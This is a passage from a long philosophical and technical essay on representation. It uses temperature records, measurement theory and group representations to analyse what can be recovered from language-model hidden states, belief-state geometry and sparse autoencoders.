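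Suppose an automated search, with no knowledge of geometry, happened to produce a network identical to AlphaFold2. The two would give the same answers to every question about proteins, so Minsky would have to call them equally good models. Kieval's proposal has the strange consequence that the new network might not represent proteins until somebody noticed that its design suited them. This seems to confuse being a representation with being one we have reason to trust. A map found in a drawer may be accurate even if nobody knows who drew it. Kieval's condition is more convincing as advice about trust, especially for proteins unlike those in the training data, where past accuracy is a poor guide.

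### The researcher or the network

Kieval observes that the network uses the representations it learns in its layers, while the scientist uses only the output. He therefore thinks that a researcher mainly learns about the network from probes and patching, for instance that it relies on humidity to forecast rain, and that these methods may not give her a representation from which she can reason about rain.

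John makes the same distinction for brains. V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, represents the pattern of light on the retina both "to the neuroscientist" and "to the rest of the brain". These claims need separate evidence. The first is true if the neuroscientist can work out the pattern from her recordings, while the second depends on what the rest of the brain receives and does. Similarly, unit *p* in the toy layer represents something to a researcher but not to the lamp.

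The philosopher Aníbal Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, argues that accounts like Suárez's fit only *imposed* representations, such as maps, equations and scale models, which people make for their own purposes. *Intrinsic* representations arise within a system and inform other parts of it. For these, he thinks, likeness to the target is often necessary. His examples include grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. He cites recordings in which animals could no longer navigate accurately when the normal relations among groups of these cells broke down, although the circuits that make decisions were intact.

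The recordings are good evidence that those circuits need a regular spatial code, but weaker evidence that likeness is part of what makes something a representation. A liberal could attribute this need to the limits of the later circuits, which can use a code laid out like space but not a scrambled one, just as most passengers can use the Underground map but not a list of coordinates.

Minsky's observer has questions that interest him, but it isn't clear what it would mean for a circuit or a layer of a network to have any. When Minsky described the model inside a man's head, he put "ourselves" in the role of the observer, B. The man relies on the model, but the observer decides which questions count and whether the man's answers are right. A researcher who fits a probe to a network is in the observer's position. She can write down her questions before she starts, and a successful probe shows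 that the activations help her answer them.

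## How much of the target must be recoverable

Once a researcher has written down her questions about a target, she can work out which of them a vehicle can answer. Let *X* be the set of states that the target could be in. For every state *x* in *X*, let *r* = *f*(*x*) be the state that the vehicle has when the target is in *x*. A question *q* has one correct answer, *q*(*x*), for each *x*. Then:

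One can answer *q* with certainty from *r* exactly when *q* has the same answer for all the states *x* that share an *r*.

To prove this, suppose first that two states share an *r* but have different answers. A reader who sees only *r* must give both the same answer, so she will be wrong about at least one of them. Now suppose that all states that share an *r* also share an answer. Then a table could list each *r* with the answer its states share, and anyone who looked up *r* would always be right. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) bases a theory of data compression on this result, and its supplement takes the result from an algebra textbook by Saunders Mac Lane and Garrett Birkhoff.

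This is why (0, 3) in the toy layer shows how much warmer the lower air is but not how warm the upper air is.

Reconstructing the target means answering the question "Which *x* is it?" The answer is different for every state, so one can find it from *r* only if no two states share an *r*, which means that *f* is injective. One can then answer every other question about the state too. A blank tape has the same *r* for every state, so one can use it to answer only questions whose answer never varies. The strict demand for reconstruction and the liberal demand for some interesting answers therefore differ in degree.

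### Rounding a temperature record

Suppose a station records temperatures from −20.0 to 39.9 degrees in steps of a tenth, which gives 600 possible readings. A clerk saves space by rounding every reading down to a whole degree, so that 21.4 becomes 21 and −0.3 becomes −1. Each of the 60 possible entries covers ten readings. A second clerk keeps only a flag that shows whether the reading was below zero, which is true of 200 of the 600 possible readings.

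| | Full reading | Whole degrees | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 600 | 60 | 2 |
| What exactly was the reading? | yes | no | no |
| Was the last digit even? | yes | no | no |
| Was it at least 21.4? | yes | yes, unless the entry is 21 | only if it was below zero |
| Was it at least 30? | yes | yes | only if it was below zero |
| Was it below zero? | yes | yes | yes |
| Information, if all readings are equally likely | 9.23 bits | 5.91 bits | 0.92 bits |

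A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Nine such answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities and ten can distinguish 1,024, so identifying one of 600 equally likely readings takes log₂ 600 ≈ 9.23 bits. The flag carries slightly less than one bit because its two values are not equally likely.

If a vehicle has *k* possible values, 2*ᵏ* different yes-or-no questions can still be answered from it, because each value can be assigned "yes" or "no" independently. The flag has two values, so it allows four questions. They are "Was it below zero?", the opposite question, and two whose answer is always the same, such as "Was it below 50?"

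But the number of values doesn't determine which questions a reader can still answer. If the first clerk had simply crossed out the decimals, there would still be 60 possible entries, from −20 to 39. But the entry 0 would then cover everything from −0.9 to 0.9, so a reader couldn't always tell whether there had been a frost. A third clerk might keep only the last digit of each reading. That digit carries 3.32 bits, over three times as much as the flag, but it doesn't help a gardener tell whether there was a frost.

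We can use one record to answer every question that another answers exactly when we can compute the second from the first. By this test, the full reading ranks above the whole degrees, which rank above the flag. The flag and the last digit can't be ranked against each other, since neither determines the other. The scale therefore runs from a blank tape at the bottom to full reconstruction at the top, but the records in between don't all fall in a single order.

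### Noise

The result about certainty is of little use when the vehicle is unreliable. Suppose the station sends the flag over a bad telephone line that reverses it one time in ten, at random. Either signal could now come from any temperature, so no question can be answered from the signal with certainty unless its answer is the same at every temperature. The signal is still useful, because if all 600 readings are equally likely, a signal for frost raises the chance of frost from 33 percent to 82 percent.

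Information theory measures what such a signal is worth. The *entropy* of the target,

*H*[*X*] = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

is the uncertainty about it beforehand, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of state *x*. The *conditional entropy* *H*[*X* | *R*] is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the state *R* of the vehicle. The difference is the *mutual information*:

*I*[*X*; *R*] = *H*[*X*] − *H*[*X* | *R*].

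Each entry in the whole-degree record leaves ten equally likely readings, an uncertainty of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The record therefore carries 9.23 − 3.32 = 5.91 bits. The flag carries 0.92 bits on a perfect line and only 0.48 on the bad one.

Unlike the result about certainty, entropy depends on probabilities. At a station where it never freezes, the flag carries no information because everyone knows its value in advance, but a reader can still use it to answer "Was it below zero?" correctly every time.

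Processing at the receiving end can't recover information lost on the bad line. If a second vehicle *S* is computed from *R* alone, then *I*[*X*; *S*] ≤ *I*[*X*; *R*], by the *data-processing inequality*. Dubois and colleagues prove a version about prediction in their supplement. Anyone who has *R* could compute *S* and then use the best method of predicting from *S*, so the best predictions from *R* must be at least as good. Sending the flag three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the second and third calls bring new information from the station.

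### Compressing for a set of tasks

Dubois and colleagues ask how small a vehicle can be if it only has to serve certain tasks. Engineers who compress photographs have usually tried to keep whatever a human viewer would notice. But programs now process most of the data, and a program that sorts photographs by subject may need very little of it. A photograph can take up a megabyte, but a detailed caption of about a kilobyte is often enough to classify it.

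Since nobody knows all the future tasks, Dubois and colleagues specify which differences the tasks ignore instead of listing the tasks. They call two inputs equivalent if no task of interest treats them differently. For example, two photographs that differ only in brightness are equivalent if every task ignores brightness. A *maximal invariant* *M* is a function that has the same value for two inputs exactly when they are equivalent, so in effect it identifies the class that an input belongs to. By the result at the start of this section, *M*(*x*) is enough to answer every question that ignores the specified differences. Identifying the class is also the hardest of these tasks, so any vehicle that makes it possible is sufficient for the rest.

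From this they derive the minimum number of bits. If one is willing to do worse on the tasks by up to δ bits (measured by a standard penalty for giving the truth a low probability), the minimum is

*H*[*M*(*X*)] − δ,

or zero if δ is larger than *H*[*M*(*X*)]. For example, recording the order of heads and tails in a hundred tosses of a fair coin takes 100 bits. If the order doesn't matter, the number of heads is a maximal invariant, and its entropy is only about 4.4 bits. For a set of tasks that never depends on tenths of a degree, the whole-degree record is as good as the full one, and nothing below 5.91 bits will serve all such tasks perfectly.

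To put the theory into practice, they altered images, for instance by cropping them, and trained one network to reconstruct the original image from a compressed version of the altered one. This network used 48 bits for a handwritten digit, compared with 130 for an ordinary neural compressor. They trained another network only to recognise which compressed versions came from the same original, without reconstructing it. A compressor that treated an image as equivalent to its caption used less than a thousandth of the bits that JPEG needed on a large collection of photographs, without making classification worse.

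These savings depend on choosing the right differences to ignore. If an engineer decides that rotation is irrelevant, a 6 and a 9 may be put in the same class, and no later program can tell them apart. The choice is only partly a matter of taste, because some distinctions matter for far more purposes than others. Farmers, electricity companies and people choosing a coat can all use a temperature in whole degrees, but hardly anyone can use only its last digit.

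### Preserving relations

A record can also lose structure without losing any information. Suppose a clerk replaces each of the 600 readings with an arbitrary code number and keeps a list of which code stands for which reading. Anyone with the list can recover every reading exactly, but a higher code number no longer means a warmer afternoon.

In 1978 the psychologist Stephen Palmer proposed a way to describe what a representation has lost. According to the University of Sussex lecture notes *Approaches to Cognitive Science*, he held that one has to specify five things: the *represented world*, the *representing world*, which aspects of the represented world are being modelled, which aspects of the representing world do the modelling, and how the two sets of aspects correspond. The notes use the example of two objects, A and B, where A is taller. One could draw a longer line for A than for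 B, write 15 for A and 4 for B, or write TALLER(A, B). "Taller than" corresponds to "longer than" for the lines and to "greater than" for the numbers. TALLER(A, B) contains the relation but not the heights. The colour of the lines has no role, and one could even use shorter lines for taller objects, provided that one told the reader.

Suppes, Pavel and Falmagne (1994), in *Representations and Models in Psychology*, define the correspondence exactly for a set of objects with one relation *R*. A function *f* into another set, with a relation *R*′, is an *isomorphism* if it covers the second set, never sends two objects to the same element, and satisfies

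*x* *R* *y* if and only if *f*(*x*) *R*′ *f*(*y*).

If we allow *f* to merge objects but keep the last condition, *f* is a *homomorphism*. Suppes and colleagues point out that measurement usually requires a homomorphism, since different things often get the same number.

Suppose that Tuesday and Wednesday were equally warm and Monday was cooler. Let *R* be "at least as warm as", and assign each day the number of days, including itself, that it was at least as warm as. Monday gets 1, and Tuesday and Wednesday both get 3. One day was at least as warm as another exactly when its number is at least as great, so the assignment is a homomorphism. The same method works for any finite set of objects if *R* holds in at least one direction between any two of them, and if *x* *R* *y* and *y* *R* *z* together imply *x* *R* *z*. We can tell from the numbers which days were warmer than others, but not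 whether a day assigned 3 was Tuesday or Wednesday.

Rounding down doesn't quite meet this definition. Readings of 21.1 and 21.9 both become 21, so the first entry is at least as warm as the second, although the first reading is cooler. Many mathematicians require only that a relation between the objects also hold between their images, not the reverse, and rounding down meets that weaker requirement.

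### Which statements the numbers support

We could just as well have given the three days the numbers 18, 21 and 21, or −5, 400 and 400, so we can't conclude from 1, 3 and 3 that Tuesday was three times as warm as Monday. Measurement theorists call a statement *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible change of scale. A change is permissible if the new numbers preserve the relevant relations as well as the old ones did.

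Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which changes both the unit and the zero point. The conversion preserves ratios of differences but not ratios of temperatures. A rise from 20 to 30 °C is twice as large as a rise from 15 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. But 20 is twice 10, while the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. To compare the temperatures themselves by ratio, one needs a scale that starts at absolute zero, on which 20 °C is only about 3.5 percent higher than 10 °C.

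| What the numbers preserve | Permissible changes | A statement that survives | One that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sameness (numbers on lockers) | any relabelling that keeps different things different | these two keys fit the same locker | locker 6 is twice locker 3 |
| Order (hardness of minerals) | any change that keeps the order | calcite is harder than gypsum | one pair is harder on average than another |
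| Differences (Celsius) | changing the unit and the zero | this rise was twice that one | 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees |
| Ratios (length) | changing the unit | this rope is twice as long as that one | this rope's length is the number 3 |

A scale that records only order doesn't support comparisons of averages. On the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which, talc is 1, gypsum 2, calcite 3 and apatite 5. Talc and apatite average 3, while gypsum and calcite average 2.5. If we renumber the four minerals 1, 4, 6 and 7, their order is the same, but talc and apatite now average 4, while gypsum and calcite average 5. We therefore can't determine which pair is harder on average by scratching one mineral with another.

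The same rule applies to the numbers a learning program produces. Grosse (2013), in *What is representation learning?*, sorts programs by the operations that make sense on their results. A program that divides data into clusters gives each item a number, but the only meaningful comparison is whether two items have the same number. Some other methods place items in a space where distances are meaningful, and for some of these it also makes sense to add the items' vectors. In a model by Paccanaro and Hinton, matrices stand for family relations, and multiplying the matrix for "father of" by itself gives "paternal grandfather of".

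Meaningfulness and recoverability are different requirements. Anyone who knows the weather code can recover the Celsius readings 20 and 10 exactly from the record and see that the first is twice the second. But that ratio depends on where the Celsius scale puts zero, so it is not a fact about the air.

### Following changes

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Allen Newell proposed what he called the representation law. Let *X* be a situation in the world and *T* something that changes it. Then

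decode[encode(*T*)(encode(*X*))] = *T*(*X*).

The law holds if encoding a situation, applying an encoded version of a change, and decoding the result gives what the change would really have produced. Suppose it is 12 degrees and the temperature is about to fall by five. A forecaster writes 12, subtracts 5, and reads the 7 as a temperature. If it is then 7 degrees outside, the law holds. Minsky's condition was similar but concerned the answers to an observer's questions.

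With the whole-degree record, some changes in temperature satisfy the law and others can't. Warming by exactly one degree adds 1 to the entry. Warming by half a degree takes 21.4 to 21.9, which leaves the entry at 21, but it takes 21.6 to 22.1, which changes the entry to 22. Both readings start with the entry 21, so no rule for changing entries can be correct for both. This is another case of the result about questions, because "What will the entry be after half a degree of warming?" has different answers for readings that share an entry.

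An approximate version of the law is more realistic. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) requires the two routes to agree only to within some small error ε for a physical system to count as a computer. It also requires a *representational entity*, a physical thing that has the problem and wants the answer. Small errors can still add up over many steps. If a clerk leaves the entry alone whenever the air warms by half a degree, the entry is still close after one step, but after twenty steps the air is ten degrees warmer and the entry is still 21.

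The group representations described in the first section, which assign a matrix to every operation, obey a law of this kind exactly. If no two operations get the same matrix, the representation is *faithful*. The quarter turns of a square have a faithful representation by two-by-two matrices, and two simpler ones by single numbers:

| Turn | Faithful | Unfaithful | Trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | [1 0; 0 1] | 1 | 1 |
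| quarter | [0 −1; 1 0] | −1 | 1 |
| half | [−1 0; 0 −1] | 1 | 1 |
| three-quarter | [0 1; −1 0] | −1 | 1 |

All three obey the law. In the unfaithful one, a quarter turn gets −1 and a half turn gets 1, which fits because two quarter turns make a half turn and −1 times −1 is 1. From these numbers one can tell only whether someone made an odd or an even number of quarter turns. The operations that get the same matrix as not turning form the *kernel* of a representation. In the unfaithful representation, the kernel consists of the half turn and not turning. Two turns get the same number exactly when they differ by a member of the kernel, so the kernel determines what one can learn about a turn from its matrix. In the trivial representation, the kernel is the whole group. By Cayley's theorem, which Suppes and colleagues discuss, every group is isomorphic to a group of transformations, so every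 group does have some faithful counterpart.

Mathematicians count the trivial case, where every transformation corresponds to no change, as a representation, even though it carries no information about the target. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) applies this point to neural networks, where researchers look for changes in the activations that match changes in a scene. A network whose activations never changed would obey the transformation law perfectly. So a claim that a network represents a set of transformations is informative only if it specifies which ones the network represents faithfully.

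### Where to set the minimum

A definition of representation could require every representation to reach some point on this scale. The strictest requirement, exact recovery, rules out Fry's hourly averages and the Underground map. Because air temperature varies continuously, it also rules out the readings to a tenth of a degree, along with every other digital record of a continuous quantity. Yet exact recovery isn't enough to make one thing a representation of another. If Fry's office had made two carbon copies of a sheet, anyone could have recovered either from the other, but each would have been about the air, not about the other copy. Allowing approximate recovery would readmit the readings, but we would then have to specify how close is close enough. A guess of 21.5 for the entry 21 is never wrong by more than half a degree, whereas a guess based on the flag may be wrong by twenty.

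Recovery up to isomorphism requires only the target's structure. Wallace (2024), in *Learning to Represent*, reviews the common objection that very different things can have the same structure. The equation for a simple oscillator describes both a swinging pendulum and an electric circuit in which charge flows back and forth, so a model isomorphic to one is isomorphic to the other. But a physicist studying the pendulum is not studying the circuit. This objection is a milder version of Newman's objection to Russell.

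Wallace adds that isomorphism relates two mathematical objects, and a pendulum isn't one. To compare a model with a pendulum, we must first describe the pendulum, in mathematics or in words, and that description is already a representation. Wallace accepts that this is circular but thinks the circularity is harmless. Explaining words with other words is similarly circular, as in Harnad's example of the Chinese dictionary, yet children learn their first language without a dictionary. If Wallace is right, isomorphism can explain how one representation relates to another, but it can't fully explain how either connects to the world.

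A more modest definition would require only that we can recover certain chosen properties. This suits engineers, who know what they want the vehicle for, but it lets in too much. If the chosen property is whether the morning was cold, the number of coats on the pegs in Fry's office might reveal it nearly every time, even though people hung them there to get them out of the way. Liberals can accept the coats as a representation, as they accept the racing heart, but anyone who rejects the heart needs a further condition.

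The weakest possible requirement is that the vehicle preserve a single distinction, but even this excludes some things that people call representations. Suppose a weather observer invents his temperature entries by rolling dice. His log has no mutual information with the weather, so nobody can recover even one distinction from it, yet it contains false reports about the temperature on particular days. In the opposite case, a thermometer that always reads seven degrees too high permits exact reconstruction, since one can subtract the seven, although every entry copied from it is false. One can calculate what is recoverable from the mapping of temperatures to entries alone, but to tell that the entries are false, one must also know what they are supposed to mean.

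## What can be recovered from the internal states of neural networks

Suppose a language model reads the sentence "It was 58 °C at El Azizia," and a researcher records its activations. She might try to reconstruct the *input*, the sentence itself. She might instead try to reconstruct the part of the *world* it describes, the actual temperature in Libya that afternoon, which was probably about seven degrees lower. Or she might summarize the activations in a few numbers and try to reconstruct the *internal state* from that summary. People call all three "reconstruction", but success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

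### Recovering the input

Several parts of a transformer discard information. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts the average from a list of numbers before rescaling it, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) come out the same. One might therefore expect different texts to end up in the same internal state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Let *r*(*s*; θ) be the activation vector at the last token of a prompt *s* when the model has weights θ. If the starting weights come at random from a continuous distribution, and training consists of a finite number of steps of gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce errors), then with probability one

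*r*(*s*; θ) ≠ *r*(*s*′; θ) for all prompts *s* ≠ *s*′.

The proof uses the fact that the squared distance between two prompts' vectors is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, which means that near every point a power series gives its exact value. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With a single weight *w*, for example, *w*² − 2*w* is zero only at 0 and 2, and a random draw from a continuous range has no chance of hitting either. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights always separates the two prompts, for instance one that makes the model copy information about the first token on which they differ. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the weights that give at least one pair the same vector still form a set with no volume. Training doesn't create such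 collisions, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none.

The theorem requires smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a corner in its graph. It also does not hold if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same starting vector.

A larger qualification is that the theorem is about real numbers, while computers store numbers with finite precision. A state in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, consists of 768 activations. With 16 bits per activation, there are at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible states. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are more possible 787-token prompts than states, and the model accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. Some prompts must therefore share a last state at that precision. But nearly all these prompts are gibberish, and the counting argument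 doesn't show that any two texts a person would write share a last state.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked directly for collisions, which they defined as pairs of prompts whose last states were within one millionth of each other. They compared all five billion pairs from 100,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In the final layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart. The researchers also took the ten prompts with the closest states and tried every possible next token, which gave more than 343 billion further pairs and no collisions.

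No two states can become identical if errors move each one by less than half the distance between the closest two. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved this and measured such distances in Llama and Qwen models. He found no collisions when he rounded the activations to 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none in models with 4-bit *weights*. The results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose activations can still take many values. Rounding the activations themselves can make different states identical. Von Strauss also points out that the proof about training doesn't cover common practices such as clipping or low-precision updates.

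An injective mapping has an inverse, but injectivity alone doesn't provide a way to compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt one token at a time. It can do this because these models process tokens from left to right, so the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, and the prompt is *ab*. The algorithm runs the model on each letter and finds that only *a* reproduces the recorded state at the first position. It then tries *aa*, *ab* and *ac*, and only *ab* reproduces the state at the second. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, this takes at most about a million trials, and trying likely tokens first saves time. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including ten random strings of tokens, in 28 seconds on average.

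SIPIT needs the model's weights and the states at every position. Someone with only the last state would have to search about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no efficient algorithm for that case. Their theorem is about one vector, but their demonstration uses one vector per token. The words "hence invertible" in the title make this difference easy to miss.

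Others have since tested or extended the result. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2 Small, also using the states at every position. It recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5 percent when they allowed more steps and checked up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie close together. Mistakes could be detected during the search because a wrong token produced a visibly wrong state, which suggests that the errors came from the search and not from missing information. SIPIT was faster and made no errors on the prompts they used for the comparison. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from internal states to the probabilities a model assigns to the next token, with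 the same caveat about finite precision.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explicitly adopts the strict criterion, defining a good memory as one from which the input can be accurately reconstructed. It also holds that transformers are invertible only for restricted inputs, such as language. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers a finite list of token sequences and not every vector one could feed into a layer. But whether a mapping is injective depends on the set of possible targets, and the set of all texts up to a certain length is a convenient choice.

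In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much text can be recovered from the last token's state alone. They trained a small network to convert that state into input for a second language model, which then reconstructed the text. With 16-token Wikipedia passages, they recovered roughly half the tokens. Scores for matching words fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, while the general topic was preserved much better. The system performed far worse when trained on states paired with unrelated texts, so the second model wasn't simply generating plausible sentences.

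The decoder guessed some details, though. One passage introduced a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, and the reconstruction had 14 films and the 80th Academy Awards. On summaries of medical cases, the decoder sometimes invented facts about the patient. By the theorem, the state almost certainly differs depending on whether the passage has 37 or 80, but a decoder trained on hundreds of thousands of examples couldn't reliably recover the number. A reader with only the decoder's output can't tell which details came from the state and which were guessed.

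### Representation as readout

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, make recoverability the definition of representation. Let *h* be an internal state and π a *readout*, some fixed procedure that extracts a signal from states. Then

*h* represents *s* if and only if π(*h*) = *s*.

A state *h* counts as a representation of *s* if π extracts *s* from it, whatever caused *h*. For example, a sleeper's brain activity can represent a dog when no dog is in the room. The states that represent *s* may cover a large region around the state that the input actually produces.

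Onoo and colleagues measured such regions by adding noise to the activations of vision and language models and trying to recover the original inputs. Mahendran and Vedaldi had shown in 2015 that the upper layers of image-classifying networks retain enough detail to reconstruct a picture. The usual method starts with an image and adjusts it until the network's activations match a target. Onoo and colleagues used the noisy activations as targets. They measured the damage by *correlation distance*, which is one minus the correlation, so 0 means a perfect match up to scale and 1 means no correlation.

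In the lower layers of VGG19, a network that classifies photographs, images could be recovered with a correlation of at least 0.9 with the originals, even when noise had reduced the activations' correlation with their true values to 0.3. The lower layers of two language models, BERT and OPT-350m, gave nearly perfect text at similar noise levels. GPT-2's results were worse but still well above chance.

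Their explanation is redundancy. If a hundred thermometers in the same field each have an independent error of five degrees, the list of readings will be far from the correct list, but its average will usually be within a degree of the true temperature. Similarly, when a layer has many more activations than it needs to describe a picture, noise can change them a lot before the picture becomes unrecoverable. They call the distance the activations can move before this happens the *representation size*. In VGG19, it was larger for images the network classified correctly than for those it got wrong, but they compared only eight of each. Images of random noise had a size of zero, perhaps partly because random pixels contain no regularities for the search to exploit.

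The definition allows misrepresentation. If a man sees a rope and reports a snake, and π is his report, then his brain state misrepresents the rope as a snake. But if a scientist could reconstruct the whole scene from his visual cortex, and π were her reconstruction, the same state would correctly represent a rope. When a readout always recovers the true input, no state counts as a misrepresentation. Onoo and colleagues aimed for this kind of readout in their experiments. What the state means to the man himself remains open, as it does for the animal that takes a twig for a snake.

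### Recovering the world

A state that retains every word of a text may contain no coherent account of what the text is about. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. A model trained on the shortest routes between places almost always generated legal turns, and a probe could usually recover the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations.

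Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model's behaviour fitted any single map. Two routes can reach the same corner from different directions. If the map doesn't distinguish between them, the same continuations are legal after both, but the model often accepted different ones. When the researchers drew a map from the routes it generated, many of the streets didn't exist, and some passed over others at impossible angles. The model also failed much more often when they forced it to take occasional detours. Models trained on random walks through the city did better on both tests, presumably because shortest routes omit many combinations of streets.

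The map came from the model's routes, so it doesn't show what a good decoder could recover from the model's activations. The injectivity theorem implies that the model's state almost certainly retains the whole list of turns. Anyone with that list and a real map of Manhattan could follow the turns and find the taxi, but the real map would supply much of the information, as the theory of friction does in the towing tank. A probe that finds the current intersection has learned something about the city from its own training, and it could succeed even if the model treats the city inconsistently.

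Vafa and other colleagues found a similar gap in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the laws that best fitted those predictions differed across sets of solar systems.

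Other experiments have had more success in recovering structure from the activations themselves. They use artificial processes in which the researcher knows exactly what an ideal observer would believe. Suppose the weather alternates between wet and dry spells that nobody can observe directly, and that it rains on 90 percent of days in a wet spell and 20 percent in a dry one. An observer who thinks the two equally likely and then sees rain should put the probability of a wet spell at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82 percent, and should update it every day. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states are called a *belief state*, and they contain all the information that past observations provide about future ones.

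When a process has three hidden states, a belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For some processes, the points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the symbols from such a process. They found a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle that reproduced the fractal, which became clearer as training went on. In another process, some distinct belief states gave the same probabilities for the next symbol. The network still represented them differently, which suggests that it also had information about later symbols.

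Later work has described the geometry in more detail. An ideal observer updates beliefs one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention heads combine information from many earlier positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that this constraint explains why transformers' intermediate patterns differ from those of exact updating. In *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), Shai and colleagues studied processes made of several parts. For five independent parts with three hidden states each, a joint probability table requires 242 numbers, while separate beliefs about each part require only ten. The networks tended to learn the separate beliefs, and to favour them early in training even when the parts were not quite independent.

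The researchers recovered an ideal observer's belief about the hidden state of the process, rather than the state itself or the input. Nobody could recover the hidden state with certainty, because the symbols don't determine it. The belief doesn't reliably identify the input either, since many histories can lead to nearly the same belief. The result is impressive because a simple map was enough to find a complicated shape that the researchers had calculated in advance. The method is harder to apply to ordinary text, since no one knows what the hidden states behind English prose are or what an ideal reader of it would believe.

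### Recovering the internal state

Interpretability researchers often run reconstruction in the other direction. They describe an activation vector by a list of features and check whether the vector can be rebuilt from the list. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, …, nearly all of them zero. The decoder has a fixed vector *dᵢ* for each entry and computes

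*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *aᵢdᵢ*,

where *b* is a constant vector. Training makes *ĥ* as close as possible to *h* while keeping most of the entries at zero. Researchers then examine the inputs that make a given entry large and give it a label such as "rain" or "French text".

A good reconstruction shows that a description leaves little out, but it doesn't prove that these entries are what the network represents, because descriptions that divide the same information differently can all reconstruct *h* perfectly. For example, the network's own units do so in the toy layer, where (0, 3) is exactly 0 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), and nobody thinks this proves that the individual units are the right features. Any reversible change of coordinates, such as the rotations described earlier, does equally well.

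Requiring sparsity is supposed to single out one of these descriptions, and it does rule out most changes of coordinates. But it favors short descriptions, which may not match the distinctions the network uses. Suppose fog nearly always comes with cold in some region. An autoencoder can shorten its description of a cold, foggy morning by using one feature, "cold fog", instead of two. It will do so even if later layers use temperature and visibility for different purposes.

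The scores can also make a reconstruction look better than it is. A common test replaces the activations with the reconstruction *ĥ*, runs the rest of the model, and measures its *loss*, an average penalty for poor predictions of the next token. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.8 with the reconstruction, and rises to 10 with the activations set to zero. The reconstruction then "recovers" 7.2 of the 8 points lost by zeroing, or 90 percent. Yet an increase from 2.0 to 2.8 could make a good model no better than a much smaller one, and the score looks high mainly because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much.

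A more informative measure of a reconstruction is the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data made from known features to test whether an autoencoder that reconstructs data well has found the true features. Their autoencoders accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data but found only 9 percent of the true features.

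Artificial data may differ from a real network's activations in important ways, and a poor reconstruction is still a good reason to distrust a list of features. But researchers need evidence beyond reconstruction quality to show that a network uses a feature. For example, McCoy and colleagues changed one symbol in their formula and correctly predicted the model's new output.

### When a state keeps everything

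These results are a problem for the view that a representation must let one reconstruct its target. In a language model, the input easily meets this requirement. The earlier result about which questions can be answered from a vehicle implies that a state that determines the input also determines the answer to every question the input settles. Suppose a prompt contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The last state almost certainly determines which primes they are, although no known method could find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. It also determines how many times the letter *e* occurs in the prompt and whether the seventh word comes before the ninth in the dictionary. If recoverability were enough for representation, the state would represent all of these.

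It would also have represented them before training, since the theorem applies to random weights, so we can't use the criterion to determine what a model has learned. Nikolaou and colleagues remark that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. But the same reasoning weakens the evidence from successful probes, because a probe may have learned to calculate the answer itself, as Sutter and colleagues' most complex maps did on untrained models.

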